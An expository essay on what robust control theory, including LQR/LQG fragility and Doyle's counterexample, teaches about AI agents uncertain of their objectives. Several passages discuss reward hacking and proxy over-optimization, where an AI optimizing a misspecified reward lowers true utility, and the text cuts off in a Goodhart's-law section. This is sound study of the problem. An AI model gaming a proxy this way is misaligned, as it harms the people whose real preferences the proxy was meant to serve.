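# What robust control teaches about agents that are uncertain of their objectives

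## Two things an agent can be wrong about

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs automatic controllers to work acceptably even when the designer's description of the machine is somewhat wrong. It took shape in the late 1970s and 1980s, after engineers found that controllers that performed very well on paper could fail on equipment that differed only slightly from the description. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face a problem that looks similar. An AI agent acts on a description of what people want, which is rarely exact, and a capable agent that optimizes it can produce results that nobody wanted. How useful the engineers' experience is here depends on how similar errors in describing a machine are to errors in describing what people want.

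### A furnace and its thermostat

Control engineering is based on feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, defines feedback as an interaction in which connected systems influence each other. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from another textbook, illustrates it with a household furnace. A sensor on the wall measures the room temperature, and a controller compares it with the desired temperature, or setpoint, and opens or closes the gas valve. The furnace warms the house, the reading changes, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which here is the furnace and the house together.

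A designer who wants the best controller needs a cost function to compare the candidates. A cost function assigns a number to each combination of a state (how warm the room is) and an action (how much gas to burn), such as the squared distance from 20 °C plus the price of the gas. AI researchers more often use a reward function, which is a cost function with its sign reversed, so higher is better. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each state, such as "burn whenever the room is below 19.5 °C". The designer also needs a model of the plant, which describes how many degrees an hour of burning adds and how fast heat leaks through the walls. The particular model the designer uses is called the nominal model.

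The nominal model may underestimate how much heat the walls leak, or the cost function may score the wrong thing. Pearson's chapter gives a mild example of the second error, in which a thermostat hangs in a living room near a roaring fireplace. The controller keeps the thermostat's reading at the setpoint, but somebody working in the study is cold.

### One function with three arguments

The expected cost of running a controller depends on the policy, the model and the objective, so it helps to write it as a function of all three:

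$$J(\pi, P, c) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ is the model (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action) and $c$ is the cost function. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less, and the $1-\gamma$ in front turns the sum into a weighted average. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same expression for rewards and writes it $J(\pi, R)$, without the model, because only the reward is uncertain in its problem.

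A designer chooses $\pi$ to make $J(\pi, \hat P, \hat c)$ small, where the hats mark best guesses. The people in the house live with $J(\pi, P^*, c^*)$, where the stars mark the truth. The gap between the two splits into a part for each error:

$$J(\pi,P^*,c^*) - J(\pi,\hat P,\hat c) = \big[J(\pi,P^*,\hat c) - J(\pi,\hat P,\hat c)\big] + \big[J(\pi,P^*,c^*) - J(\pi,P^*,\hat c)\big]$$

The first bracket keeps the stated cost function and changes only the model. It comes from model uncertainty, or not knowing exactly how the plant responds to actions. The second keeps the real plant and changes only the cost function. It comes from objective uncertainty, or not knowing exactly which outcomes people prefer. The designer can estimate the first bracket by running the furnace for a winter and comparing the fuel bills and temperature logs with the forecast, but can't estimate the second from those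 records because they don't show people's preferences.

Some recent work separates the two errors in this way. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) sets separate budgets for how far the transition probabilities and the rewards may deviate from their nominal values. In other settings only one error is possible. Developers often train a language model by asking people to compare pairs of answers, fitting a reward model to the comparisons, and then training the language model to score well on it. The next state is the text so far plus whatever the model has just written, so the dynamics are deterministic and the relevant unknown is the reward, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

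The objective also enters $J$ in a simpler way than the model does. A policy and a model together fix the occupancy measure, which is how often the system visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. $J$ is the cost of each pair weighted by that frequency, so it is linear in $c$, and averaging over several possible cost functions gives the same answer as using the average cost function. Suppose a household wants either 18 °C or 22 °C, with 22 three times as likely, and the cost is the squared distance from whichever it wants. The average cost of holding the house at $T$ degrees is

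$$\tfrac14(T-18)^2 + \tfrac34(T-22)^2 = (T-21)^2 + 3$$

The best choice is 21 °C, just as if the designer had known for certain that the household wanted 21. (The 3 is a constant that no choice of temperature can remove.)

Uncertain models can't be averaged this way. Suppose the furnace lights each morning with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The chance that it lights two mornings in a row is the average of 0.25 and 1, or 0.625. A designer who uses the average probability, 0.75, gets 0.5625. Under a fixed policy, model errors can compound from step to step instead of only adding up as cost-function errors do.

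Feedback also reduces the effect of a wrong model but not of a wrong objective. Pearson's chapter quantifies the benefit using a simplified model of a car's cruise control, in which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph. A controller without feedback sets the throttle at a tenth of the desired speed, and on a 1% grade the car slows from 65 mph to 60. A controller that multiplies the measured speed error by 10 cuts the effect of the hill by a factor of 101, to about 0.05 mph. Feedback helps in a similar way when the model is wrong. If a degree of throttle really adds only 9 mph, the car without feedback does 58.5 mph, while the car with feedback slows by less than 0.1 mph. But if the passengers wanted 55 mph and somebody entered 65, feedback holds the car near 65 more tightly, because the loop measures speed and not what the passengers want.

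### The standard model

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the practice of treating the objective as settled the "standard model" (*If We Succeed*, 2022). In this model, people define the objective, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it. Chess programs and route planners both fit this description. Russell believes there is very little chance of writing an objective down completely and correctly outside artificial settings like these. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

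Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain of their objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. The standard model remains as a special case, for tasks where people can state the whole objective. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine would be unsure of the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they kept assuming that it knew the objective perfectly. Russell finds it odd that they took so long to drop that assumption. His criticism applies somewhat less now that there is a growing literature on uncertain rewards.

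Control theory shares the standard model, and Russell lists it alongside AI, economics, statistics and operations research as a field in which researchers optimize objectives without saying where they come from. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) similarly describes the classical control problem as finding the best control input given the cost function, the dynamics and the initial conditions. But Russell's description doesn't fit all of control theory. Since a 1964 proposal by Rudolf Kalman, one line of work has studied the inverse problem of recovering the cost function from observed behavior when the dynamics are known.

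In practice, the objective is also less fixed than the textbook problem suggests. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, set out the design philosophy of the period. The first step is to "pretend that there is absolutely no uncertainty"; later steps bring back sensor noise and disturbances. The designer writes the cost function, including the weights that set how much a deviation matters compared with the effort of correcting it. Athans admitted that choosing those weights "is not a simple matter". There was no agreed method, and designers usually relied on experience and on simulations with different trial values. They used a quadratic cost partly because penalizing large deviations keeps the plant in the region where a linear model is accurate, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. So the cost function in a control problem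 is often adjustable, and an engineer who dislikes the simulated result changes the weights and tries again. This deals with uncertainty about the objective, but only before the controller goes into service. Russell wants information about preferences to keep arriving afterwards, at run-time.

### The argument for borrowing

If control engineers started from the same assumption about objectives, and learned the hard way to distrust a similar assumption about models, it is natural to ask whether the second lesson applies to the first assumption. Laid out in full, the case that it does has five premises:

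1. Optimal designs are fragile to errors in what they take as given.
2. This holds for errors in the objective as well as errors in the model.
3. Designing for a set of possibilities gives guarantees.
4. A usable set can be had for objectives.
5. The cost in performance is acceptable.

Agents that are uncertain of their objectives should therefore borrow methods from robust design. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues more broadly that formal control theory, including robust control, should be central to AI alignment research.

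A design is fragile if it performs much worse when its assumptions are slightly wrong, not just slightly worse, as any design would. In control, a fragile design can fail completely, because feedback can make a system unstable. Engineers found that even LQG controllers, which are optimal for linear plants with noisy sensors, can be very close to instability. The first premise rests on a suspicion that optimization itself causes fragility, because a procedure that makes the fullest possible use of a description will also exploit the parts that are false.

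To extend this to objectives, we need cases where a nearly right objective leads to badly wrong behavior. Pearson's chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. AI researchers call this kind of behavior reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues use a precise definition of it. The agent has a proxy reward, which stands in for a true reward that nobody can write down. The proxy correlates with the true reward on the states and actions visited by a reference policy, which is some known way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

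The guarantee in the third premise is close to a matter of definition. Let $C$ be the uncertainty set, the collection of cost functions that a design must handle. If the true cost function $c^*$ is in $C$, then for any policy

$$J(\pi,P,c^*) \le \max_{c\in C} J(\pi,P,c)$$

A designer who minimizes the right-hand side therefore gets the lowest available upper bound on the true cost. With rewards instead of costs, this rule is called maximin: choose the option whose worst result is best. In the example where the household wants either 18 °C or 22 °C, setting the house to 21 °C has an average cost of 3, but costs 9 if the household wants 18 °C. Setting it to 20 °C costs 4 either way, and no other setting has a lower worst-case cost. The same reasoning applies to models. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), an agent with only an approximate model plans for the worst model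 in a set around it, and the value it computes is a lower bound on the value it will actually get. For rewards, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy. The bound holds if the true reward is in their set and the policy keeps to states and actions that the reference policy also visits.

None of these guarantees hold if the truth is outside the set, which is called misspecification. If the household wanted 25 °C, holding the house at 20 gives a loss of 25, not 4. A set wide enough to leave nothing out has a worst case so bad that it gives no guidance, so a usable set has to contain the truth and still be small enough to rule things out. In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Abram Demski argues that putting a probability distribution over possible utility functions only moves the problem, because the distribution then has to be right.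 Demski proposes instead to imagine an adversary with limited power to deceive the agent about its true utility function, and to look for policies that do well whatever the adversary does. A commenter doubted that this gains anything, because they expected a suitable class of adversaries to be about as hard to describe as a suitable class of utility functions.

Protecting against the worst case can worsen average performance. Keeping the house at 20 °C instead of 21 °C lowers the worst-case loss but raises the average loss from 3 to 4. With a wider uncertainty set, the average loss can rise much more. In the method that Liu and colleagues propose, the designer controls this tradeoff through the assumed correlation between proxy and true reward. Assuming a lower correlation gives more protection against a bad proxy but lets the agent make less use of a good one. How much average performance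 is worth giving up depends on the application and on the designer's alternatives.

### Learning the objective instead

The designer could have let the agent learn the desired temperature. Pearson's chapter notes that some thermostats now do this, using a motion detector to tell when anybody is home. If the household in the example turns the dial to 22 °C on the first evening, a controller that adopts that target has a cost of zero from then on, while the cost of the robust setting, 20 °C, stays at 4 all winter.

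Russell's case for objective uncertainty depends on this possibility. As the arithmetic of the 21-degree house showed, an agent that will never learn more about the objective can replace its uncertainty with an average and act as if the average were the true objective. Russell suggests that this may be why AI researchers neglected the subject for so long. The replacement is no longer valid when the agent could get more evidence, because it can then wait, ask, or choose actions that keep its options open. Russell and colleagues formalized the idea as the assistance game, in which a machine works for a person whose reward function it does not know.

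According to this rival answer, all five premises can be true without the conclusion following, because a robust design keeps sacrificing performance to guard against ignorance that may be temporary. But learning helps only if the evidence arrives before the agent does anything harmful that it cannot undo, and if the agent reads that evidence correctly. Russell gives the example of a machine that watches a chess player make a losing move and, assuming that people act perfectly rationally, concludes that the player wanted to lose. Learning also still requires a good set of candidate objectives. A thermostat whose only candidates are 18 °C and 22 °C will never arrive at 25 °C, however often somebody turns the dial.

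## Why optimal controllers turned out to be fragile

The belief that optimal designs are fragile comes in large part from one episode in control engineering. During the 1970s, theorists proved that one optimal controller, LQR, stays stable even when the designer's model of the plant is badly wrong in certain ways. They hoped that LQG, a more practical version, would share this tolerance. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published a small example in which it does not. LQR measures the whole state of the plant, while LQG has to estimate it from noisy sensors. The two are otherwise designed the same way, so comparing them shows fairly precisely where the fragility comes from.

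### LQR and its margins

LQR stands for linear-quadratic regulator. The plant is linear: its state $x$, a list of numbers such as an aircraft's pitch angle and pitch rate, changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the state and the control $u$. The cost is quadratic, so it adds up squared deviations and squared effort over all future time:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad \text{cost} = \int_0^\infty \big(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\big)\,dt$$

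The matrices $A$ and $B$ make up the nominal model, and $Q$ and $R$ contain the weights on deviations and effort. The optimal policy is $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is a constant matrix that a computer finds by solving the Riccati equation.

The simplest useful example has one state, $\dot x = x + u$. Without control, any deviation grows, like the tilt of a broomstick balanced on a palm. If the cost is $qx^2 + u^2$, the optimal gain is $K = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, which is at least 2. Suppose the actuator delivers $m$ times the push the controller commands. The plant then follows $\dot x = (1 - mK)x$, and deviations die out as long as $mK > 1$. This holds for any $m$ above one half, with no upper limit.

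LQR has the same tolerance in general. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace it to an inequality that Kalman proved. Imagine cutting the feedback loop at the control input and sending in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The plant and controller change its size and timing, and a complex number $L(i\omega)$ records both changes. If $L(i\omega) = -1$ at some frequency, the returning wave exactly sustains itself, and the loop is at the edge of instability. For an LQR loop with one control input,

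$$|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency,}$$

so $L$ always stays at least 1 away from $-1$. If the real gain is $m$ times the nominal one, the dangerous value of $L$ becomes $-1/m$. For every $m$ above one half, that point is less than 1 away from $-1$, where $L$ never goes. An extra phase lag of $\varphi$ puts the dangerous point at a distance of $2\sin(\varphi/2)$, which is less than 1 for any lag under 60°.

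Engineers call these tolerances the gain margin and the phase margin. An LQR loop stays stable if its gain falls to half the nominal value or grows without limit, or if its phase shifts by up to 60°. *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, guarantees these margins when the weights are positive, the cost has no terms that mix state and control, and the controller has access to every component of the state. In the editorial *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, Safonov and Fan (1997) credit P. K. Wong, a student of Michael Athans at MIT, with extending the gain margin in 1975 to several control channels at once. Safonov and Athans did the same for the phase margin a year later.

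These results raised hopes because errors in gain are common. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) pointed out in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* that the force from an aircraft's control surface depends on the pressure of the oncoming air, so a change of speed alters the gain of every loop at once. Designers using older methods had relied on gain and phase margins for decades to allow for such changes. Wong and Athans (1975) explained that a loop with reasonable margins could stay stable despite shifted parameters or a saturating actuator, though it would perform somewhat worse. Optimal design now seemed to provide generous margins automatically. But Wong and Athans also noted that researchers had neglected the robustness of LQG, and that in practice LQG designs worked very well if the models were fairly accurate.

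### Estimating the state

Few real plants have a sensor for every component of the state. The magnetic levitation rig in the MIT course has three state components, and the students measure two. Differentiating a position reading to get a velocity doesn't work well, because it amplifies the sensor noise.

The standard remedy is the Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant. If the sensors read $y = Cx$ plus noise, the estimate $\hat x$ follows

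$$\dot{\hat x} = A\hat x + Bu + G(y - C\hat x)$$

The first two terms predict how the state will change. The last term corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected readings. The matrix $G$ is large when disturbances to the plant are strong compared with the sensor noise, since the readings should then get more weight than the prediction. Designers can compute $G$ by applying the LQR algorithm to a mirror-image ("dual") version of the model, as explained in the MIT notes.

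The G in LQG stands for Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that the theory assumes for the noise. The LQG controller applies $u = -K\hat x$, where $K$ is the gain that LQR would use if it could measure the state exactly. This is an instance of certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the best estimate were the truth. The separation principle, a theorem, shows that this controller is optimal under the theory's assumptions. An engineer can therefore design $K$ without considering the sensors and the estimator's gain $G$ without considering the cost function, and the resulting controller minimizes the expected cost.

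The reason is visible in the estimation error $e = x - \hat x$. Subtracting the filter's equation from the plant's gives

$$\dot e = (A - GC)\,e + \text{noise}$$

The control $u$ cancels out of the estimation error because the plant and filter respond to it identically, so nothing the controller does can make the estimate better or worse. This cancellation requires the filter's $B$ to equal the real plant's $B$.

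### A submarine and a fighter

According to Safonov and Fan, early attempts to apply LQG to realistic problems had begun to disappoint by 1975. In a classified study on which Athans consulted, Systems Control Inc. designed an LQG controller for a Trident submarine. In nonlinear simulations of moderately rough seas, the submarine unexpectedly surfaced.

The other disappointment was a study of the F-8C Crusader, a jet that NASA used for testing digital flight controls. Athans, Greene and colleagues described the design in 1975 in *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*. The flight conditions varied too much for one fixed controller, and the project's rules excluded airspeed and altitude sensors. So they designed LQG controllers for the separate flight conditions, ran several at once, and blended their commands according to how probable each condition seemed from the sensor readings. They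 noted that a controller designed for one condition might make the aircraft unstable in another. They rated the overall performance in simulations at that stage as very good, but Safonov and Fan quote a later paper from the project as saying that the study had exposed "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need for "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory.

Safonov and Fan blame both failures on inattention to stability margins, but neither case isolates that cause well. For the submarine, they rely on comments by Athans in the report of a 1979 workshop. The F-8C project tested a scheme for switching among controllers, so the way it blended them could have been at fault as much as the controllers themselves.

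The editorial is more convincing about the state of the field. In 1971 Athans had already named dealing with modeling inaccuracy as the most pressing need, and Rosenbrock and McMorran had complained that LQG theory ignored the essential requirement that a system stay adequately stable when its loop gains change in any combination. Few people acted on either warning. Most textbooks had reduced the phase margin to an aid for estimating a loop's response, and theorists assumed that the designer began with a sufficiently accurate model.

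### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle examined whether LQG controllers have any guaranteed margins. The full abstract of his paper is "There are none," as Stephen Tu quotes it in the blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017).

The plant in the example has two states, one control and one sensor:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

A random disturbance $w$ of intensity $\sigma$ acts on both states together, and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The actuator's true gain is $m$, which the designer assumes is exactly 1.

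Solving the two Riccati equations gives a controller $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$ and a filter that adds $d\,(y - \hat x_1)$ to the rate of change of each estimate, where

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

Plant and filter together have four states. Their deviations die out only if all the roots of a certain fourth-degree polynomial have negative real parts, and this requires all its coefficients to be positive. Only the last two coefficients depend on $m$, and they give the conditions

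$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + (1-m)df > 0$$

With $q = \sigma = 1$, both $f$ and $d$ are about 4.24 and their product is 17.9. The conditions then allow $m$ only between about 0.875 and 1.056. They are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to 0.921. An actuator 6% stronger or 8% weaker than its specification makes the loop unstable.

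As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, so does $df$, and the interval closes around 1:

| $q$ and $\sigma$ | $f$ and $d$ | Range of $m$ from the two conditions | Range of $m$ from the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.875 to 1.056 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.931 to 1.007 | 0.938 to 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.9904 to 1.0001 | 0.9905 to 1.0001 |

In the last row, the system reaches the limit of stability when the actuator is 0.01% too strong. Since the designer can make $q$ and $\sigma$ arbitrarily large, no margin, however small, holds for every LQG controller.

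On the same plant, a larger $q$ makes LQR more tolerant of a wrong actuator gain, whereas it makes LQG less tolerant. If the designer could measure both states and apply the same gain $f$, the loop would be stable for every $m$ above $2/f$, which is 0.47 when $q$ is 1 and 0.02 when $q$ is 10,000.

The difference comes from the filter. When $m$ is not 1, the control no longer cancels out of the estimation error, which now follows

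$$\dot e = (A - GC)\,e + (m-1)Bu + \text{noise}$$

The sensor never reads $x_2$, so the filter has to compute it from the readings of $x_1$ and the commands sent to the actuator. If the actuator is too strong, every command pushes the estimate away from the truth. The controller then bases its next command on the wrong estimate, which adds to the error. This creates a second feedback loop that the designer did not know about. In both stability conditions, the gain error $m-1$ appears multiplied by $df$, so an aggressive controller and an aggressive filter amplify each other's effect.

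The resulting instability can be slow, so a short test might not reveal it. With $q = \sigma = 1$ and $m = 1.06$, a deviation doubles roughly every 60 time units, whereas in the uncontrolled plant it doubles in less than one.

A better sensor does not necessarily help either. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, studied a discrete-time version of the example, where the controller acts at regular intervals instead of continuously. They set the sensor noise and the penalty on effort to the same value and let it shrink. The optimal cost approached a constant, but the controller became increasingly sensitive to errors in the actuator gain. They also showed that if a designer has to estimate that gain from experiments, reducing the noise and penalty a hundredfold raises the amount of data needed for a given excess cost about a thousandfold. This holds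 for any learning method once data are plentiful.

### How typical the example is

Doyle's single counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it can't show that all LQG designs, or even most, are fragile. His example is also unusual in that the disturbance $w$ hits both states at once and with equal force. As a result, $df$ never falls below 16, and no choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ lets the gain rise by more than 6.25%.

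The result changes if the disturbance enters only $x_2$, where the control also acts, because raising $\sigma$ then widens the range of stable gains. With $q$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, the range is still narrow, from 0.91 to 1.08. It grows to 0.52 to 6.05 when $\sigma$ is a million, and to 0.47 to 167 when $\sigma$ is a trillion, which is close to what LQR achieves. A large assumed disturbance at the control input makes the filter rely less on the predicted effect of each command and more on the sensor, which is the right precaution when the actuator gain is uncertain.

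One repair is therefore to design the filter as if the plant had noise that it doesn't have. Lee and colleagues note that this restores robustness but gives up some performance on the stated objective. The noise also has to be in the right place. In Doyle's original example, raising $\sigma$ makes the controller more fragile, because that disturbance doesn't resemble an actuator error. Such repairs were a first step towards methods like H∞ control, which builds the possible model errors into the design problem.

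The plant is not especially hard to control. A PID controller, which combines the present error, its running total and its rate of change, can stabilize it with a standard tuning for any actuator gain above a third of the nominal value. It tolerates less delay than the LQG controller (about 0.08 time units against 0.13) but handles errors in gain far better. Ben Recht, who teaches machine learning and control at Berkeley, writes in a 2026 blog series that PID controllers work on loosely specified systems, whereas optimal control "wants to work on very specified systems".

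Lee and colleagues describe their version of the example as contrived, with no immediate physical application. But they also found similar sensitivity in a plant that is stable without control, so instability in the plant is not the whole explanation. They note that similar sensitivities occur more generally in systems that respond strongly to control in some directions and weakly in others.

LQG methods are now common in model predictive control, where a computer repeatedly re-solves an optimal control problem as new measurements arrive, and engineers seldom mention poor margins. Cases like Doyle's may be rare when the designer chooses sensible weights. Designers also usually go through rounds of simulation and reweighting, which weed out designs that behave badly. To the extent that this checking explains the good record, a designer who skips it because the controller is optimal risks ending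 up with a fragile one.

Doyle came to think the original hopes had been misplaced even for LQR. In *Robust and optimal control* (1996), he wrote that LQR's guarantees were "of no practical value" and called the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly". He did not give his reasons there, but two are easy to find. First, the guarantees cover changes in gain and phase, and a plant can differ from its model in many other ways. When $q$ is a million, LQR on Doyle's plant has excellent gain and phase margins, yet a delay of about 0.0016 time units is enough to make it unstable. Second, the guarantees apply only to continuous time. Lee and colleagues give a discrete-time LQR example with full state measurement in which the permitted increase in gain is less than $2\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the penalty on effort. If $r$ is 0.0001, a 2% increase is too much.

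Estimation can make an optimal controller fragile, and so can a very small penalty on control effort. Optimization doesn't always produce fragility, since continuous-time LQR controllers are robust to errors in gain. But the LQG cost function contains no term for model error, so minimizing it will increase sensitivity to that error by any amount if doing so lowers the nominal cost even slightly.

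In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht attacks the broader idea that optimal control is a universal model for decisions under uncertainty, in which "you just need the right cost function and proper Bayesian updating." He writes that the LQR margins were "a bit of a mathematical illusion", because the policy becomes exceptionally fragile as soon as it includes Bayesian reasoning about measurements. In a later post, he adds that if a robustness problem appears in simple linear cases, nobody should just hope that it is absent from hard nonlinear ones.

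The warning is sound, but the claim about Bayesian reasoning is too strong. Moving the disturbance to the control input restored nearly all of the LQR margins, even though the controller still used a Kalman filter. The filter in Doyle's example fails because its model allows for sensor noise and disturbances to the plant but treats the actuator gain as known exactly. This is misspecification. Like the thermostat with only two candidate temperatures, the filter will never arrive at a value its designer left out.

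## What small errors in an objective do to an optimal policy

Doyle showed that an optimal controller can fail when the actuator is 0.01% stronger than the model assumes. The equivalent test for objectives is to design a controller using an exact model but a slightly wrong cost function, then evaluate it with the correct cost function.

### A wrong weight

Take the one-state plant $\dot x = x + u$ again, and suppose the true cost is $\int (x^2 + u^2)\,dt$. Under the controller $u = -Kx$, a deviation that starts at $x_0$ shrinks like $e^{-(K-1)t}$, so the true cost is

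$$\int_0^\infty (1+K^2)\,x^2\,dt = \frac{1+K^2}{2(K-1)}\,x_0^2$$

The best gain is $K^* = 1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41. A designer who believes the weight on $x^2$ is $q$ instead of 1 will use $K = 1+\sqrt{1+q}$.

| Believed weight $q$ | Gain $K$ | Extra true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 3.5% |
| 1 (correct) | 2.41 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.45 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 2.73 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 101 | about 2,000% |

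Doubling the weight costs about 1%, and even a tenfold error costs less than a quarter. The reason is visible in a rearrangement that Bernharsson and Åström, in *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, use to derive LQR. It splits the cost into a part that no controller can avoid and a penalty for using the wrong gain:

$$\text{cost} = K^* x_0^2 + \int_0^\infty (K-K^*)^2\,x^2\,dt$$

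The penalty depends on the square of the error in the gain. A 10% error in the weight changes the gain by only 1.4%, so the penalty is negligible.

The loop is also stable in every row. A policy that lets $x$ grow has infinite cost under any positive weight, while other policies have finite cost, so the optimal policy always brings $x$ back to zero. *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time* (Georgiou and Smith, 2008) gives the general result that if the control can influence every part of the state, and every part of the state shows up in the cost, then the Riccati equation has exactly one positive-definite solution, and the controller it gives is stable.

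LQG controllers also stabilize the system for any such weights, provided the model is exact. A wrong weight can still do harm indirectly. In Doyle's example, a larger $q$ makes the system less tolerant of errors in the actuator gain.

### A weight of zero

The argument for stability fails if the designer leaves $x^2$ out of the cost altogether. Doing nothing then costs nothing, so the optimal policy is $u = 0$. The deviation grows forever and the true cost is infinite. The change is abrupt: as the believed weight shrinks towards zero the gain approaches 2, and at zero it drops to 0. This would happen even if the true weight were only a millionth. (Engineers sometimes set the weight to zero on purpose, as the MIT notes do for the magnetic levitation rig, but they then impose stability as a separate requirement, which in this example restores the gain of 2.)

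So LQR tolerates a badly wrong weight much better than a missing one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies missing terms in a more general setting. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and utility rises with each of them. The attributes depend on limited resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

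Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The person values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The system's proxy objective counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources to the first two, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the others are zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. They found the same eventual loss in utility whichever two attributes the proxy included.

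In this example, the damage stops when the attributes the proxy omits reach zero. The main theorem shows that utility falls below any given level under two conditions. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each attribute has diminishing benefits and takes at least a minimum amount of resources to raise. Under these conditions, no choice of proxy or optimization algorithm avoids the loss.

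The theorem covers only where optimization ends up, not how long the early gains last, so a robot that stopped in time could still have helped. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute uses up resources, since a robot has no reason to reduce an attribute that takes no resources to preserve. If the robot can hold the unmentioned attributes constant, every gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. But in the example, holding them constant would leave nothing to gain, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units.

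### Jumping from corner to corner

AI researchers more often work with problems that have finitely many states and actions, where the optimal policy responds to errors differently. As the first section explained, the value of a policy is linear in its occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. A slight change in the reward usually leaves the best corner the same, but as the change grows, at some point another corner becomes the best and the optimal policy jumps to it.

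Suppose a furnace can burn gas or oil, and the true reward is 1.00 for a day on gas and 0.99 for a day on oil. A proxy that overrates oil by 0.02 switches the optimal policy from gas every day to oil every day. The policy changes completely, but the true reward falls by only 0.01 a day.

This holds in general. Suppose the proxy $\hat R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $R$ for every state and action. $J$ is a weighted average of rewards, so it too changes by at most $\varepsilon$ for any policy. If $\hat\pi$ is best for the proxy and $\pi^*$ is best for the true reward, then

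$$J(\hat\pi,R) \ge J(\hat\pi,\hat R)-\varepsilon \ge J(\pi^*,\hat R)-\varepsilon \ge J(\pi^*,R)-2\varepsilon$$

The regret, or shortfall from the best policy for the true objective, is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) bounds how much an agent's performance can differ between training and deployment, and its bound includes a similar term. For a task of $H$ steps, a reward error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step adds $H(H+1)\varepsilon$ to this bound.

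A reward error that is small everywhere can't cause a disaster of the kind Doyle found, partly because the problem is finite and discounted. In the same setting, small errors in the transition probabilities also have a limited effect, although the limit grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. However, real proxies are rarely accurate everywhere.

### Goodhart's law

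In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An exam score, for instance, reflects knowledge until students have a strong enough incentive to cheat.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often this happens in small decision problems: open grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip over, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. In each problem, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy to different degrees, from a random policy to the optimal policy for that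 proxy, and recorded the true reward at each level.

The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization of the proxy continued.

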